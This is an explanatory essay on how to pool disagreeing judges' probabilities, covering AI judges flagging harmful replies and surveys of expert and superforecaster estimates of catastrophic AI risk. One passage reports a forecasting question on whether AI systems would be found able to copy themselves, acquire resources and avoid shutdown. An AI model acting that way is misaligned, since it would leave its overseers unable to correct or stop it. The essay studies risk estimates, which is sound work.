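Suppose ten judges estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply is harmful and split like the drug panel, with five at 2% and five at 90%. A needless human review counts as a loss of 1, and a missed harm counts as a loss of 20. If the probability of harm is p, skipping the review has an expected loss of 20p. Reviewing has an expected loss of 1 − p, assuming the reviewer always reaches the right answer. A review is therefore worthwhile if p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

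The linear pool's 46% and the geometric pool's 30% both trigger a review. The multiplicative pool's 0.02% does not, but that pool would give almost 100% if it assumed a 1% base rate of harm instead of 50%. A majority vote is tied, so an eleventh judge would decide it.

A developer could instead let any single judge raise the alarm. If nine independent judges each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless replies, 37% of harmless replies (1 − 0.95⁹) will set off at least one false alarm. A single alarm can also trigger a review under the linear pool. If each judge outputs a probability of 90% when it raises an alarm and 2% otherwise, one alarm among nine judges brings the average to 12%, which is enough for a review. The table compares the rules at the 5% threshold, assuming that each judge also detects 70% of harmful replies and that all errors are independent.

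| Rule | Alarms needed | Harmless replies sent for review | Harmful replies sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge, or linear pool | 1 of 9 | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| Geometric pool | 2 of 9 | 7% | Over 99.9% |
| Majority vote | 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 90% |
| Multiplicative pool, from 50% | 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 73% |

In an example with 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, reviewing every reply that any AI judge flags causes about 3,700 needless reviews. Requiring two flags reduces this to about 700. A majority vote causes almost none but misses about ten harmful replies. Even if each miss counts as much as 20 needless reviews, for a total of 200, majority voting has the lowest total loss of the three rules. The judges in this example are very overconfident. When one of them assigns a 90% probability of harm, the reply is harmful only 12% of the time.

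If all nine judges made the same errors, every rule in the table would flag 5% of harmless replies and 70% of harmful ones. A split into camps can matter even more. If only three of the nine judges can recognise a certain kind of harm, a majority vote will never catch it, while a single-alarm rule would catch 97% of those cases and a two-alarm rule 78%. Requiring two alarms may be a reasonable compromise for such a panel, but the developer should test it on replies already known to be harmful or harmless.

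Xu measured a similar trade-off on real judges. When the panel reported conflicting evidence if any judge did, it wrongly took a side on 10.0% of the claims with conflicting evidence, down from 18.7% under majority voting. But its accuracy on claims with clear evidence fell from 78% to 67%.

### Reviewing splits or averaging them

Averaging may be enough when a developer only wants to compare two systems over thousands of answers, because individual disagreements matter less. The developer should still treat each answer, rather than each vote, as one observation. In up to 28% of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a difference looked statistically significant when every vote was counted as independent, but not in a test based on response pairs.

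When a decision concerns one person or one output, a reviewer can check a disputed fact, whereas averaging the ratings does not check it. Results from Kohli roughly indicate how well splits identify the cases that need checking. In the first set of 1,000 items, at least one judge disagreed on 681. The majority was wrong on about 251 of these and on 29 of the unanimous items. Reviewing every split would therefore have meant checking 68% of the items and would have covered 90% of the errors, compared with 68% for a random selection of the same size.

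Splits between judges were a useful signal, but the remaining errors were in unanimous verdicts. Since 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, they would also need review under the 5% standard. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so panels with easier cases may need fewer reviews. Developers should still review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, which would also help them estimate the correlation between judges' errors.

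Human review is less useful if the reviewers are unreliable. If they catch only half of the harmful replies they see, the threshold for review rises from about 5% to 9%. In some cases, people may know no more than the AI judges. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a company's paper about its own product, describes a panel that predicts which of two versions of a web page did better with real visitors. The panel gives no verdict when its votes are too evenly split.

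When a moderate voting margin was required, the panel gave verdicts on 49% of the tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the real results was 0.29 on those tests and 0.14 on all the tests. On separate tests, its unanimous verdicts did no better than chance, although there were only 33 of them. Fifteen experienced practitioners were right 48.5% of the time on a balanced set of 50 tests, and Dooskin estimates that they were equivalent to only 1.8 independent experts. Sending similar practitioners the cases on which the panel withheld a verdict would probably have added cost without improving the predictions.

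Adding reviewers can't settle a dispute about standards. A fourth examiner would only have added another vote on the Thai essays, while a ruling from the Bar Council could apply to every later candidate who omits the decisive section. A reviewer who sees the marks broken down by camp can check the facts or refer the disputed criterion to whoever is responsible for it, but she has no reason to do either if she sees only an average of 5.3.

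## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

No ruling or outcome can settle, in time to be useful, how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity this century, whereas the Thai Bar Council can rule on what its marking scheme means and a drug panel eventually learns what the regulator decided. Policymakers who want a figure for AI risk have to rely on surveys, which usually summarize each group's answers with a median.

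### The 2026 figures

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 AI experts, a smaller group of superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from LEAP's ninth wave, run in May and June 2026. The survey asked forecasters how likely AI was, in each of two scenarios, to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

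| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, with no scenario specified, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If one person gave all three figures for 2050 (5% under rapid progress, 1% under the other scenario and 2% with none specified) and thought only these two scenarios were possible, she would have to put the chance of rapid progress at 25%. The panel's medians don't imply this, because each can come from a different expert.

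The estimates also depend heavily on how severe the event has to be. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of event, although they had been less worried than experts about extinction in earlier surveys.

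A median doesn't show how far experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the panel's first three waves, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts and each forecaster's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A report that gives only the median expert's own range leaves out the disagreement.

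The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier and a three in four chance of 2065 or earlier. That range describes a typical expert's uncertainty. Because the 2050 date assumes agreement before 2100, someone who gave exactly these answers would put the overall chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%.

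### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters and experts were further apart in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts from June to October 2022. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI, in which extinction includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
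| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations. After months, neither group had persuaded the other to change its forecasts much.

Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption reduced the ratio between the two medians from about nine to six.

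Nobody could score the long-range forecasts against outcomes, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. The scores are a weak reason to give these people more weight, because the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had long discussed forecasts with one another, and the top fifth of AI experts was just five people.

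### Two camps or one wide spread?

The individual answers fit two overlapping groups with very varied opinions better than two separate camps, though either could produce medians of 0.38% and 3%. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding those who answered exactly zero. All but two of the 29 AI experts gave estimates spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 1,000 to near-certainty, with no sign of a gap in the middle. The differences within each group are much larger than the eightfold difference between the medians.

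On an ordinary probability scale, about half of the superforecasters' estimates are bunched below 0.4%. This bunching could reflect a separate camp or a single skewed distribution concentrated near zero.

Some of the spread may come from how people express small probabilities. The tournament's organisers also asked members of the public about the risk of extinction from any cause. When they asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell from 5% to roughly a millionth of that. Averaging log odds would treat a gap caused by question format as an enormous difference in belief.

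### Pooling the camps of 2023

The best-known split over AI risk comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues that recruited people because they disagreed. It brought together eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI for eight weeks in 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put extinction risk below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned participants were researchers whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

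The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. During the study, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

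The table pools one figure from each camp, its median. "Severe harm" includes AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 17% | 6% | 0.5% |
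| Severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 21% | 17% | 4% |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% | 22% |

In the first row, the linear pool is over 300 times the multiplicative pool. The multiplicative figure is below even the sceptics' median because both camps' figures are below 50%, and this method treats any figure below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe. In the last row, the linear and geometric pools are almost equal. An organiser can remove most of the split by widening the definition of harm and extending the deadline, even if no one changes their mind.

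The gap between the camps is larger on the second question than on the first in percentage points (31 versus 20), but smaller in log odds (3.8 versus 5.3). Rosenberg and colleagues describe the forecasts on the second question as closer, which is true only on a scale that emphasises ratios.

The individual forecasts also left no clear gap between the two camps, even though the study had recruited participants to form two camps. By the end of the study, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned camp put it at 2.4%.

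The median of all 22 final forecasts is therefore 2.2%. If everyone had given their camp's median, the overall median would have been 10%, and a twenty-third participant could have moved it to 0.12% or 20%. The real panel's median is less sensitive to one extra participant, but it still depends on whom the organisers invite. The next table gives the pools of the individual forecasts and shows how they change if one camp is twice as large, with the same mix of opinions within each camp.

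| Rule | Twice as many sceptics | Equal camps | Twice as many concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Median | 1% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Geometric pool | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

The median changes by a factor of ten, the geometric pool by a factor of seven and the linear pool by a factor of two. Because the organisers chose equal camps for the sake of debate, no figure in the middle column estimates what experts in general believe.

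The geometric pool is also sensitive to the smallest forecasts. One sceptic raised a forecast from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, making the last tenfold increase "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another sceptic's recorded forecast rose from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million after a typing error was corrected. Without these two changes, the geometric pool of all 22 forecasts would have been 0.7% instead of 1.2%. Neither example supports the argument that very small probabilities reflect strong evidence.

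The linear pool has the opposite weakness. It depends on how many sceptics there were, but hardly on whether they put the risk at 1% or 1 in a million. The concerned camp contributes 98% of the total, so if every sceptic had said zero, the pool would have fallen only from 11.9% to 11.7%.

### What the camps disagreed about

Members of each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of their disagreement. Both camps expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

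The two camps disagreed more about what would happen next. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The camps also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

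The concerned camp also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with precedent must argue this way. Another replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records is a strong sign of a bad argument. The second reader's point would be more convincing if those records covered similar questions, but most evidence on superforecasters' accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years.

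Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. If U is an existential catastrophe and C is an event that might happen first, they measured the value of finding out about C as

P(C) × R(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × R(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

where R is relative entropy, here measuring how far the news would move the forecaster. They compared this with the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. Suppose someone puts U at 20% and C at 35%, and would move to 28% if C happened and to about 16% if it didn't. For her, the answer to C is worth about 2% as much as certainty about U. The most useful question for a typical participant was worth about 5% in the concerned camp and 10% among the sceptics.

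One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant put this at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%. For a typical pair with one member from each camp, the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

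A positive finding wouldn't move everyone's estimates in the same direction. Two sceptics said they would raise theirs to 5%, from 0.02% and 0.5%. A concerned participant said they would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI system willing to demonstrate such abilities openly is probably on our side. If a user treated the camps as rival hypotheses, the same finding would raise the concerned camp's weight from 50% to 96%. The camp would gain this weight for forecasting AI's abilities well, although much of the dispute is about what AI would do with them.

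Many participants would learn more from a change of mind among people they trust. The sceptics' top question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and one of the concerned camp's top questions was whether respected alignment researchers would change their views. Updating on the views of informed colleagues may be reasonable, but if people already defer to them, the eleven members of a camp represent fewer than eleven independent opinions.

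### How the 2022 forecasts have done

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

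| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these outcomes were four independent tests of two rival hypotheses, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. A user who had started with equal weights would give the experts 98% of the weight, and her linear pool for extinction by 2100 would rise from 1.7% to 3.0%. But all four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If together they count as only one typical test, the odds fall to about 3 to 1 and the pool to 2.3%.

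Even that adjustment is hard to justify, because a forecaster can be right to expect fast progress and still be wrong about danger. In the same tournament, experts were more over-optimistic than superforecasters about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Perhaps the experts expected all kinds of technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

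Correcting the forecasts that turned out to be wrong makes more sense than giving less weight to the people who made them. If superforecasters expected AI to progress too slowly, the user can look at the 1% risk they gave on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. That is over four times their estimate without that assumption in the follow-up survey, but still well below the experts' 6%.

More recent results on the speed of progress agree. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted their views since. In the 2026 panel, their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years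 earlier than the experts'. Weighting them by their 2022 forecasts might therefore penalise them for a view they no longer hold.

### A share mistaken for a probability

Poor wording can distort a pooled figure before anyone chooses a pooling rule. The panel's first report, from November 2025, said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best match. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose it.

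An expert's best answer to the survey can be far from her own probability. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, more than twice her probability. A colleague who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects 22% of the panel to choose that scenario anyway, would give the same answer.

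Converting the published average back into a probability requires knowing what each respondent assumed about the rest of the panel. Some respondents probably answered the simpler question anyway, and at least one has said so. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from, so "rapid" could be the best match for a future that fitted none of them well.

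The Institute worded the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Asking experts both for their own probability and for how they expect the panel to vote would have solved the problem.

### Median, mean or separate figures

Most surveys of AI risk publish medians, because a few careless or extreme answers can't move them far. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was also about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters on the resolved questions. But those questions were mostly about ordinary developments, and a median can fail to show that a minority think a catastrophe is likely.

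Medians can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. Averages add up to 100% whenever each expert's figures do, so Murphy and colleagues reported averages for their scenario question.

The case for the mean is strongest when a policymaker is comparing expected losses. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth, however large that risk is. The programme's benefit is then proportional to the risk, so a policymaker who thinks the 2023 camps are equally likely to be right should use the linear pool's 10%, which gives a reduction of one percentage point. The fact that the study had eleven people on each side is not enough reason to use that figure. The highest answers also have a large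 effect on a survey's mean. One of the 22 participants, at 55%, supplied about a fifth of the total.

With separate figures, the policymaker can see whether choosing a rule is necessary at all. By the sceptics' median, the same programme would reduce the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. If that is enough to justify its cost, which is quite possible for inexpensive measures, both camps support it. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

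The choice of pooling rule may decide whether an expensive measure seems worthwhile. If a restriction on AI development were worthwhile only when the risk was above 5%, the linear pool's estimate would justify it but the geometric pool's would not. A report to the policymaker should therefore give each camp's median and range, explain how the organisers recruited the panel, and state what each camp would believe if AI progressed quickly. She can then apply her own weights and see how much they change the pooled estimate.

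Pooled forecasts from AI models need the same treatment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses an ensemble of leading models to forecast catastrophic risks every week. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits a probability with a short rationale. The models can also estimate the risk under faster or slower AI progress, and for events of many sizes, without tiring as human experts would. But they can read the published surveys, so a forecast close to the experts' median may only be a repetition of it.
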